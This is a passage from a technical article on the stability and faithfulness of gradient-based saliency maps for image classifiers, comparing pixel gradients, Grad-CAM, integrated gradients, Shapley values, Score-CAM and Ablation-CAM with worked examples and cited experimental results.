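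Batch normalisation makes gradients less stable in networks without shortcuts. In a plain 50-layer network without it, units tend to be either always on or always off, and a unit that never switches can't shatter gradients. With normalisation, most units are on for about half of the inputs. The original VGG16 has neither shortcuts nor batch normalisation, so $1/2^L$ probably exaggerates the shattering there even before training.

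### Few layers lie above a late feature map

In the theorem, $L$ is the number of layers between a unit and the output. It includes nearly every layer of the network for a pixel, but only the layers in the head for an activation in a late feature map. In VGG16, a pixel's gradient passes through 15 ReLU layers, while the gradient at the last convolutional layer, taken after its ReLU, passes through two. The correlation between the gradients for two unrelated inputs would be 0.00003 at the pixels and 0.25 at the late layer. If nine in ten active units in each layer stay on, the correlations would be 0.21 and 0.81.

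For "layer4" of a ResNet, $L = 0$ and the correlation is exactly 1, which agrees with the constant weights found earlier. So the gradients that Jalwana and colleagues distrust should be far more stable than pixel gradients, which are the source of the reputation for instability.

### Small changes to the image

Most measurements on trained networks test changes to the input pixels. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) state the usual requirement in *Robust Explainability* that a small input change that doesn't alter the network's decision should not change the saliency map much.

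Ghorbani and colleagues tested the stability of gradients on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images with SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. As a baseline for their deliberate attacks, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients and for two more elaborate methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which measure importance relative to a reference image. Two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%.

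The same noise rearranged importance within small areas of the maps without substantially changing their overall shape. This matters to someone who reads a map pixel by pixel, but someone who only wants to know which part of the image was important would notice much less. A Grad-CAM map with 49 values is too coarse to show more than that.

Deliberate changes did more damage. In a photograph of a trailer truck, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it without changing the predicted class. Their explanation starts from the number of pixels. Take a score $S = g(w \cdot x)$, a weighted sum of the pixel values followed by one smooth function. A change $\delta$ in the image alters every entry of the gradient by the relative amount

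$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\; g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

Suppose the weight vector $w$ has length 1 and each pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$, giving a vector of changes $\delta$. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$ in size. If an attacker matches each sign to the sign of the corresponding weight, $w \cdot \delta$ can reach $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. This helps explain why a deliberate change can have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. It also fits the greater robustness found on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller.

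In the model, however, the relative change is the same for every pixel, so the whole map grows or shrinks by a common factor. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise their maps before comparing them, which removes that factor. A normalised map can change only if the network has at least two hidden units that weight the pixels differently and react differently to the perturbation. Real networks have many such units, which the model leaves out. In tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the direction in image space that disturbs the map most can be perpendicular to the direction that changes the score most, so the map can change a great deal while the score barely changes.

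An unstable gradient can still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues maintain that the map accurately reports the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and they attribute the difference between the two maps to the network. If the network's sensitivity really has changed, a map that met the requirement of Nielsen and colleagues by staying the same would misreport it.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much gradient instability depends on the network. They compared two ordinary image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, with adversarially trained versions. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. They added Gaussian noise of size 0.1 to 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly,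 and compared the pixel gradients before and after.

Bansal and colleagues measured similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 if the noise leaves the order of the pixels intact and around 0 if it scrambles the order completely. The average was about 36 times higher for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below about 0.03, which means the noise destroyed almost all of their ranking. Rank correlation counts all pixels, including the many with gradients close to zero, whose order is nearly arbitrary. This may partly explain why the result looks worse than the one for SqueezeNet. They also say they added a large amount of noise, so the comparison doesn't show what a barely visible change would do.

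### Training for steadier gradients

Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the networks that Bansal and colleagues used, from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50. The steadier map explains the retrained network, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know why the original network produced its output.

It is also not obvious that adversarial training should steady the gradient. It rewards a network for keeping its prediction when the image changes a little, which limits how far the scores can move. A function can stay within narrow limits and still wiggle, though, and then its gradient varies a lot. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, looked for this problem and added a remedy called feature-map smoothing. They insert a block near the start of the network that blurs each feature map with a small Gaussian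 filter, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A_{\text{out}} = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(\text{blurred } A).$$

The block stays in place during training and use, so the network averages activations as it computes its score, and the gradient reflects that averaging. Grad-CAM averages gradients after the network has computed its score without averaging activations this way.

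Bhusal and colleagues trained networks normally, adversarially, and adversarially with smoothing on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). For each data set, they computed saliency maps for 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. To measure how stable the maps were to input changes, they added noise to the images that left the predicted class unchanged and compared the structure of the maps. Normal training gave the least stable maps. Adversarial training made them more stable, and smoothing increased stability further, most clearly on ImageNette.

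On the output side the order was different. The measure here is relative output stability, for which lower values are better:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\; \epsilon\big)}.$$

Here, $\phi$ is the saliency map, $z$ is the list of raw class scores, $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A high value means the map can change a lot while the scores change little. The next table gives the results for plain pixel gradients. The Gini index measures how concentrated a map is, from 0 if all pixels are equally important to 1 if a single pixel has all the importance.

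| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Normal | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Normal | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
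| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training sharpened the maps but worsened their output-side stability on all three data sets. Smoothing recovered about two thirds of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST, about four fifths on ImageNette, and almost none on CIFAR-10, where the difference of 0.01 is too small to interpret. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper reports both 4.36 and 4.16 for what appears to be the same smoothed network.

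On ImageNette, replacing the Gaussian filter with a simple mean lowered the value to 2.52, better than normal training. On CIFAR-10, moving the block deeper into the network made output-side stability slightly worse.

Bhusal and colleagues read the table as showing a trade-off between sharpness and stability. The measure itself could produce at least part of this result. Adversarial training makes the scores less sensitive to changes in the image, which shrinks the denominator. If the relative change in the map halves from 20% to 10% while the change in the scores falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5, even though the map has become steadier. The numerator can also inflate the ratio, because it divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original importance, and sharper maps have more pixels close to zero. The finding holds for maps relative to scores, and it doesn't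 contradict the input-side result that adversarial training makes the maps themselves more stable.

Their theoretical case for smoothing is weaker than their experimental evidence. They bound the change in the gradient by the curvature of the activation function, but only for the one-unit model $g(w \cdot x)$, in which the saliency map never changes once it is rescaled.

People preferred the smoothed maps in a study by Bhusal and colleagues. The participants, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, saw 60 pairs of images and gradient maps and rated each map from 1 to 5. The mean ratings for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, they were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the smoothed version as the most comprehensible.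 Participants called the normal maps noisy and often found the adversarial ones sharp but incomplete. The ratings can't measure whether a map was right, because participants had no way of knowing what each network had relied on.

### Late layers and separate training runs

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand compare how pixel gradients and the late-layer maps of Grad-CAM vary when the network changes but the image stays the same. For each of three architectures, they trained 30 copies that differed only in their random initial weights and training image order. All 30 copies of ResNet18 performed about equally well on ImageNette, with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

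The signal-to-noise ratio for each image is $\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\mu$ is the mean map over the copies and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation at each pixel. When the ratio is below 1, the variation between the copies' maps is larger than their mean.

| Map | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | ImageNette: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
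| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

So the pixel gradients of two equally good networks can highlight quite different parts of an image. For one picture of a golf ball, Woerl and colleagues found a network whose map had almost no overlap with the mean map. They picked such examples by hand, but the low ratios are averages over whole validation sets or large parts of them.

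Moving to a later layer raised the ratio in every column, and VGG19, which has hidden layers in its head, had the lowest top-layer ratio on both data sets. Both patterns fit the idea that fewer nonlinear layers mean steadier maps, but the ratio is somewhat biased towards Grad-CAM. Pixel gradients can be positive or negative, so pure noise averages towards zero and would give a ratio of about 0.18 over 30 copies. Grad-CAM usually ends with a ReLU, which removes negative values and so stops noise from averaging towards zero. Noise that was bell-shaped around zero before the ReLU would give a ratio of about 0.7. The ResNets' top-layer ratios are well above 0.7, so the advantage of late layers is probably real but smaller than it looks in the table.

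The table also doesn't measure the overreaction that Jalwana and colleagues describe. The ResNets' top-layer weights don't change with the activations, so the variation in those columns arises because each copy learned its own features and class weights. This variation doesn't matter to someone who wants to explain one particular network, but it does matter to a researcher who uses the map to find out, for instance, which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. Woerl and colleagues recommend that such researchers average the maps of many networks, which raises the ratio by a factor of about 5.5 with 30 networks. The averaged map shows what networks of this type tend to find in the data, which may not match what any single one of them found.

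To separate the effects of depth, width and nonlinearity, Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST with one to four convolutional layers and between 4 and 128 filters, 20 copies of each. The signal-to-noise ratio of the pixel gradients rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters and fell with more layers. Adding ReLUs or max pooling lowered it most. But kinks don't seem to be necessary for noisy gradients, because VGG19 had softplus instead of ReLU in the ImageNette runs and the results were not qualitatively different. This fits the earlier softplus example, although that example concerned changes in the activations, not differences between training runs.

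### Attention layers

Attention has no kinks either, and its lack of a global Lipschitz bound, or limit on steepness, doesn't by itself make the gradient unstable. But the output of attention is a weighted average of its inputs, so it can't leave their range. A slope that would soon carry the output out of that range has to flatten first, which changes the gradient.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Let the inputs be three numbers, $x_1$, $c$ and $-c$, and let the output at the first position be their weighted average, with weights proportional to $e^{x_1 x_j}$ for each input $x_j$. (This is dot-product attention without any learned weights.) At $x_1 = 0$ all three weights are equal, the output is zero, and its slope with respect to $x_1$ is

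$$\frac{2c^2 + 1}{3}.$$

With $c = 1$ the slope is 1, and moving $x_1$ to 0.5 lowers it only to 0.87. With $c = 10$ the slope starts at 67. It has to fall, because at that slope the output would pass 10, the largest input, before $x_1$ reached 0.15. At $x_1 = 0.5$ almost all the weight is on that input, the output is 9.9, and the slope is 0.75. The gradient has changed by a factor of about 90 without any switch.

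Whether a trained network reaches such a steep region depends on how far apart its inputs are and on its learned weights. Transformers, the networks built around attention, rescale the numbers before each attention layer. This limits the spread of the numbers, but the learned weights can widen it again.

The question matters more for saliency maps in vision transformers than in a ResNet. Many vision transformers divide the image into patches and add one extra position, the class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. The class score depends only on the class token's final value, so the gradients at the final patch activations are zero. A gradient-weighted map of the patches must therefore use activations from before the last attention step. The head then includes attention, so the weights are no longer constant. Woerl and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues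 tested only convolutional networks and left transformers to future work, so their figures don't show how much these weights vary in a trained vision transformer.

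## Does a large gradient mean that an activation matters?

In the example head $y = a_1 + 5\max(0, a_2 - 1)$, gradient times activation for the second position is 5.05 at $(1.00, 1.01)$. But setting $a_2$ to zero lowers the score only from 1.05 to 1.00, so the product overstates the activation's contribution by a factor of about 100.

The gradient correctly measures how sensitive the score is to $a_2$. A gradient of 5 predicts that the score rises by 0.5 if $a_2$ rises by 0.1, and it does. The mistake is to read the gradient, or its product with the activation, as a contribution, meaning the amount of the score that the activation supplied.

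The product goes wrong because it is only a linear estimate. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the DeepLIFT method, points out that gradient times input uses the slope at an input's current value to estimate the effect of replacing that input with zero. The estimate follows the tangent line from that value down to zero. In the example, the tangent has a slope of 5 and matches the score only for the first 0.01 of the decrease. The score then stops falling, but the tangent continues for another 1.00, which adds a spurious 5.00 to the credit.

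With a linear head, the tangent and the function coincide, so the product is exactly the amount by which the score would fall.

A gradient can also be small when an activation matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then saturates, meaning that it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

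### Three explanations for noisy gradients

Whether a noisy gradient map is misleading depends on what causes the noise. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) collect three explanations from earlier work, all of them about gradients at the pixels.

The noise may be informative. Smilkov and colleagues point out that pixels scattered across the image may be central to the network's decision. A network's output need not depend on the pixels that people would look at, and the gradient is by definition the network's exact local sensitivity. On this view, the messiness of the map reflects something true about the network.

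Kim and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, then deleted background activations from the network's intermediate layers in random order. On average, the score of the correct class stayed above the highest score of any other class throughout, and for most images the predicted class didn't change. In another experiment, they pasted the same random patch of 10 by 10 pixels into the upper left corner of every training image and trained a new network. Test accuracy was 73.1%, against 74.6% without the patch, so the network had still learned to classify the images. However, the gradient at the patch was not zero.

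They conclude that these results refute the idea of informative noise. The results do count against the strong version, in which bright background pixels decided the class. But the first experiment tracks which class wins, and background activations could change the score substantially without changing the winner. The gradient could also be faithful in the patch experiment. The patch never varied during training, so training didn't teach the network to ignore changes in it, and altering one of its pixels might really change the score. In that case the gradient would correctly measure the score's sensitivity to the patch, even though the patch carries no information about the class.

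Another explanation is that the noise in a saliency map consists of meaningless local fluctuations, since training does nothing to make the derivatives of a piecewise linear network vary smoothly. Smilkov and colleagues illustrate this by moving in small steps from an image to a copy with added noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. If a derivative depends on details nobody can see, a viewer learns little from its value at a single image.

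This is fairly direct evidence that pixel gradients fluctuate, although it comes from one example. It is weaker evidence that the fluctuations cause the visible noise, and Smilkov and colleagues call their case a plausibility argument that needs further support. Woerl and colleagues also found noisy gradients in softplus networks, which have no kinks, so kinks can't be the only cause. Kim and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to irrelevant features, which pass through the ReLUs because their activations are positive and then contaminate the gradient.

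The remaining explanation is saturation. An important feature may have raised the score to a level where a little more or less of that feature makes no difference, so its gradient is small. Saturation alone explains dark areas on the object but not bright specks in the background. However, if the gradients on the object shrink, rescaling the map by its largest remaining value makes everything else look brighter.

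All three explanations can be true of the same map. Their relevance to Grad-CAM depends on the head. A linear head's raw score has no kinks and can't saturate. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) warns that Grad-CAM's gradients may almost vanish when the network gives a class a score close to 100%. This can happen when software differentiates the probability instead of the raw score, but rescaling the map usually undoes the shrinkage. Saturation is harmful when it occurs in hidden layers, where some units have saturated and others haven't.

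Kim and colleagues also traced the background noise backwards through Inception V4, a deep image classifier. Irrelevant features had relatively small gradients in the late layers, but the noise grew towards the input because backpropagation multiplies gradients layer after layer. This is another reason not to assume that criticisms of pixel maps apply to maps taken at a late layer.

### Integrated gradients

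Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by replacing the gradient at one point with an average along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, works as follows:

1. Choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image or a set of activations that are all zero.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$.
3. Compute the gradient at every point on the line and take the average.
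4. Multiply each input's average gradient by the distance that this input has moved.

For input $i$, this gives

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the line covered so far.

In the example, the line runs from $(0, 0)$ to $(1.00, 1.01)$. The derivative with respect to $a_1$ is 1 along the whole line, so the first position's credit is $1 \times 1.00 = 1.00$. The derivative with respect to $a_2$ is zero for the first 99.01% of the line, until $a_2$ passes 1, and 5 for the remaining 0.99%. Its average is 0.0495, so the second position's credit is $0.0495 \times 1.01 = 0.05$. At $(1.00, 0.99)$ the credits would be $(1.00, 0)$, so crossing the threshold changes the second credit by 0.05, whereas gradient times activation changes by 5.05.

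The two credits add up to 1.05, the score minus the baseline's score of zero. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets us interpret each credit as a contribution to the change in output. Gradient times activation lacks completeness, since its credits in the example add up to 6.05.

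Software can compute the gradient only at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to check this. They space the points evenly, ending at the input. With 20 steps, only the last point in the example lies above the threshold, so the second position gets 0.25 and the total is 1.25 instead of 1.05, which fails the check. With 50 steps, the second position gets 0.10 and the total is 1.10. This is just within 5%, although the second position still gets twice the credit it should. A network with many sharp bends needs more steps, and they used 100 to 1000 for a translation network.

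The choice of baseline can matter much more. If $(1, 2)$ is a typical pair of activations and we use it as the baseline instead of $(0, 0)$, the first position gets no credit, because its activation equals the baseline, and the second gets $5 \times (1.01 - 2) = -4.95$. An activation that counted slightly for the class now counts heavily against it. Both results are correct, but they compare the activations with different things, first zero and then typical values. The baseline matters even for a linear head, because its credits are $W_k(i,j)$ times the difference between each activation and its baseline.

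There is no general rule for choosing the baseline to compare an activation with. Gradient times activation implicitly uses zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues note. For feature maps taken after a ReLU, zero naturally means that there was no match for the filter. Zero is more awkward for images. If it stands for black, black pixels get no credit, so the map for a black ball on a white background could never highlight the ball, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. Shrikumar and colleagues compare handwritten digits with an all-zero image because that is the background. For DNA sequences, they use either the expected frequencies of the four bases or an average over shuffled versions of the sequence.

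Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit among activations that act together, because every path from the baseline to the input gives the right total and different paths can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. Averaging over many paths can do so too. An input's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the change in output when that input switches from its baseline value to its actual value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the inputs one at a time. The next table compares these methods, with a baseline of zero, and the test of setting one activation to zero while leaving the other alone.

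| Head and activations | Score | Gradient times activation | Setting one to zero | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 + 5\max(0, a_2 - 1)$ at (1.00, 1.01) | 1.05 | (1.00, 5.05) | (1.00, 0.05) | (1.00, 0.05) | (1.00, 0.05) |
| $1 - \max(0, 1 - a_1 - a_2)$ at (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $\min(a_1, a_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

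The running example is an easy case because its two activations don't interact. In the second row, which comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, either activation is enough to produce the full score, so removing one changes nothing and neither appears to matter. In the third row, from Sundararajan and colleagues, both activations are necessary for the score. Removing either one eliminates it, so the credits from removal add up to twice the score. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller activation, while Shapley values split it equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), argues that every such method depends on choices like the reference and the path, and that researchers should report these choices with the map.

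The path can also introduce noise. Halfway between a black image and a photograph is a darkened photograph, which may be unlike anything in the training data, yet the gradient there counts as much as the gradient at the original photograph. In the patch experiment of Kim and colleagues, integrated gradients assigned a non-trivial amount of credit to the irrelevant patch. This may not be an error, because the network had never seen an image with a dimmer patch, and its score may have depended on the patch's brightness. But the result shows that integration doesn't ensure that a map identifies what is relevant to the task. Integration doesn't guarantee stability either, as the tests by Ghorbani and colleagues showed.

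Kim and colleagues also compared how well different methods rank the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. They overwrote the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured its accuracy, which should fall if the ranking is good. Mean accuracy over several amounts of overwriting was 0.557 for plain gradients, 0.556 for a random ranking, 0.541 for gradient times input and 0.543 for integrated gradients. So multiplying by the input seems to have helped a little, while integration added no further improvement that this test could detect.

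DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, gets a similar result from a single backward pass. At each ReLU, it replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. In the running example, the hidden unit's output rose by 0.01 while $a_2$ rose by 1.01, so the multiplier is $0.01/1.01$ and the second position again gets $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$. But these ratios don't obey the chain rule, so the credits can differ between networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that both compute $\max(0, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ for non-negative inputs. At $(3, 1)$, DeepLIFT's rule gives credits of $(1.5, -0.5)$ for one network and $(2, -1)$ for the other. Integrated gradients give $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both.

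### Masking the image

Some methods avoid gradients and find each channel's weight by experiment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, give two reasons for doing this. One is saturation, and the other is what they call false confidence, meaning that a channel with a larger Grad-CAM weight may contribute less to the score. In their example, three channels have weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they kept only the part of the image that each channel highlights, the channel with the largest weight raised the score the least.

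This example is less damaging than it looks. A weight is a rate of change, and Grad-CAM multiplies it by the activations before drawing the map. Even in a linear head, where that product gives a channel's exact contribution to the score, a weakly active channel can have a large weight and contribute very little. The experiment also tests an image region rather than the channel itself, because every channel in the network responds to whatever the region contains.

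Score-CAM turns the same experiment into a method. It enlarges a channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that the image stays bright only where the channel was active. The network then computes the class score of the masked image. After doing this for every channel, Score-CAM applies a softmax to the resulting scores $S_k$ and uses the results as channel weights:

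$$w_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

The published algorithm first subtracts the score of a baseline image from each $S_k$. This does not change the softmax's output, because it subtracts the same number from every score.

Rescaling each feature map to the range from 0 to 1 removes the strength of the activations, so a faint pattern and a strong one of the same shape produce the same mask. The softmax makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class. The softmax also exaggerates differences between scores. If two masked images score 10 and 5, the first channel's weight is 148 times the second's.

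Wang and colleagues found that they needed this exaggeration. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, their "tiger cat" map highlighted both animals when they used the raw scores as weights, but only the cat when they used the softmax. The raw scores were probably too similar in size to separate the channels that respond to the cat from the rest. The softmax gives a better-looking map here, but its weights no longer measure how much each channel adds to the score.

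On 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG16, Wang and colleagues kept only the half of the pixels that each method marked as most important and measured how far the class score fell. The average drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The test favours Score-CAM because Score-CAM also chooses its weights by masking the image and measuring the score. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more general problem that a score can change simply because the altered image is unnatural. The same doubt applies to the weights that Score-CAM derives from such images.

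Score-CAM also takes a lot of computation because it needs one forward pass per channel, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and 2048 for that of ResNet-50. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) criticizes gradient-free methods in general for being computationally heavy. To reduce the computation, *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values.

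### Setting feature maps to zero

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, intervene inside the network, which avoids unnatural images but can still produce combinations of activations that no image would cause. They set one whole feature map to zero, run the head again, and record the new score $y_{-k}$. The channel weight is the relative drop:

$$w_k = \frac{y - y_{-k}}{y}.$$

Their motivation is again saturation. They show photographs of two objects, such as a person and a bottle, for which VGG16's output is saturated and Grad-CAM's map for one object spreads to the other. These are selected examples, but harmful saturation is at least possible in VGG16 because its head has hidden layers.

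If gradients mislead because of hidden layers, removing activations should work better than using gradients in VGG16 but make little difference in a ResNet. Desai and Ramaswamy report results that fit this prediction. They kept only the pixels each method ranked highest and measured how much the network's confidence in the class fell, where a smaller drop is better.

| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM |
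|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| VGG16 | 30% | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| AlexNet | 20% | 76.4% | 80.7% |

Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM still produce different maps for ResNet-50, since one or the other did better on about 75% of the images. With global average pooling and a single fully connected layer, removing channel $k$ lowers the score by $u_k$ times the channel's mean activation, which is the channel's full contribution. Ablation-CAM then multiplies this contribution by the feature map, which counts the activations a second time. If all activations of one channel double, its contribution to the score doubles, but its part of the map grows fourfold relative to the other channels. Of the two maps, only Grad-CAM's is an exact breakdown of the score for this kind of head, apart from the bias and the final ReLU.

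Removal also fails to fix saturation when the saturated channels are redundant. Two channels might both respond to a dog's ear, with either one enough for a high score, as in the second row of the earlier table. Setting only one of them to zero then leaves the score unchanged, so both get a weight of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues make this objection to perturbation methods in general.

Removing a whole feature map also can't distinguish between its positions. Suppose that the two activations in $y = a_1 + 5\max(0, a_2 - 1)$ belong to the same channel. Setting the channel to zero removes the entire score of 1.05, so its weight is 1 and the map is $(1.00, 1.01)$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 1 and 5 to get a weight of 3, and its map is $(3.00, 3.03)$. After rescaling, the two maps are identical and make the positions look almost equally important, although the first activation contributed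 1.00 to the score and the second contributed 0.05.

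## What is gained and lost by averaging gradients over a feature map?

Grad-CAM replaces all the gradients of a feature map with their mean. Jalwana and colleagues say this dampens the gradients' overreactions, while Draelos and Carin say it causes Grad-CAM to highlight places that the network didn't use. Both effects can be calculated, and their size depends on the network's head.

### How much the mean steadies the weights

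Backpropagation computes the gradients for a given input exactly, so it isn't obvious what counts as an error in them. Here it means the difference between the gradient at a position and the value that gradient typically has when the activations vary slightly around their current values. Suppose a feature map has $N$ positions and these errors have standard deviation $s$ at each of them. If the errors are independent, their mean has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{N}$, which is 7 times smaller than $s$ on a 7 by 7 grid. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the mean is

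$$\frac{s^2\,\big(1 + (N-1)\,r\big)}{N}.$$

A modest correlation removes much of the benefit. The table gives the standard deviation that remains after averaging, as a fraction of $s$.

| Correlation $r$ | 7 by 7 grid | 14 by 14 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the grid grows, the remaining fraction approaches $\sqrt{r}$. Averaging over more positions therefore helps much only if the errors are nearly independent.

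In a head with ReLUs, gradient changes at different positions probably aren't independent, because a hidden unit that switches on or off changes the gradients at many positions at once. The channel weight, which is the average of these gradients, jumps by the unit's outgoing weight times the mean of its incoming weights from that channel. If the incoming weights are positive at some positions and negative at others, the changes mostly cancel. But if the unit adds up a feature over the whole map, its incoming weights are all similar, and averaging removes almost none of the change.

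The head $y = a_1 + 5\max(0, a_2 - 1)$ lies between these cases. When its hidden unit switches on, the gradient with respect to $a_2$ jumps by 5 and the gradient with respect to $a_1$ doesn't change. The root mean square of these two changes is 3.5, and the mean gradient jumps by 2.5, so averaging leaves about 71% of the disturbance.

Averaging helps most with max pooling, because when a different activation becomes the largest, one gradient falls by as much as another rises. With two positions, $r = -1$ and the formula gives a variance of zero, which is why the mean gradient didn't change in the earlier max pooling example.

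### What the mean discards

Before the final ReLU, the difference between the position-wise map and the Grad-CAM map is

$$\sum_k (G_k - w_k) \odot A_k.$$

This is exactly what averaging discards. Added up over all positions, it equals

$$N \sum_k \mathrm{cov}(G_k, A_k),$$

where the covariance compares the gradients and activations of one channel across its positions. It is positive if the head gives a feature more weight in the places where the feature is strong. In the 2 by 2 example from the beginning, the position-wise map adds up to 1.9 and the Grad-CAM map to 1.4, so averaging discards a net 0.5. The loss at single positions is larger, with 1.2 too little in the top left corner and 0.6 too much in the top right.

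Draelos and Carin describe the same loss channel by channel. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight, which can only rescale the map's pattern of strong and weak positions or reverse all its signs. A head can weight positions differently, so that a feature raises the class score on the left of the image, for example, and lowers it on the right. In the head $y = a_1 - a_2$, the gradients are 1 and $-1$, so their mean is zero and Grad-CAM's map is blank for every input. This includes activations of $(2, 0)$, for which the first position supplies the entire score of 2.

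The running example shows both the gain and the loss. When $a_2$ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the channel weight goes from 0.5 to 3. The next table shows each map divided by its maximum, the way software scales maps for display. The contributions come from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

| Hidden unit | Contributions | Position-wise map | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.99) |
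| On | (1, 0.05) | (0.20, 1) | (0.99, 1) |

The Grad-CAM map hardly changes, but in both states it wrongly shows the two positions as equally important. The position-wise map is correct while the unit is off. Once the unit is on, the position-wise map shows the second position as far more important than the first, and the Grad-CAM map is closer to the contributions.

Some of Grad-CAM's stability in this example comes from the rescaling. The channel weight grew sixfold, but dividing by the maximum hid this because there was only one channel. Suppose the head also adds the two activations of a second channel, 2 and 0, each with a constant weight of 1. The Grad-CAM map is then $(2.5, 0.50)$ before the switch and $(5, 3.03)$ after it. On the displayed map, the second position rises from 20% to 61% of the maximum, a smaller jump than in the position-wise map, where it rises from zero to the maximum.

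### A head with a single fully connected layer

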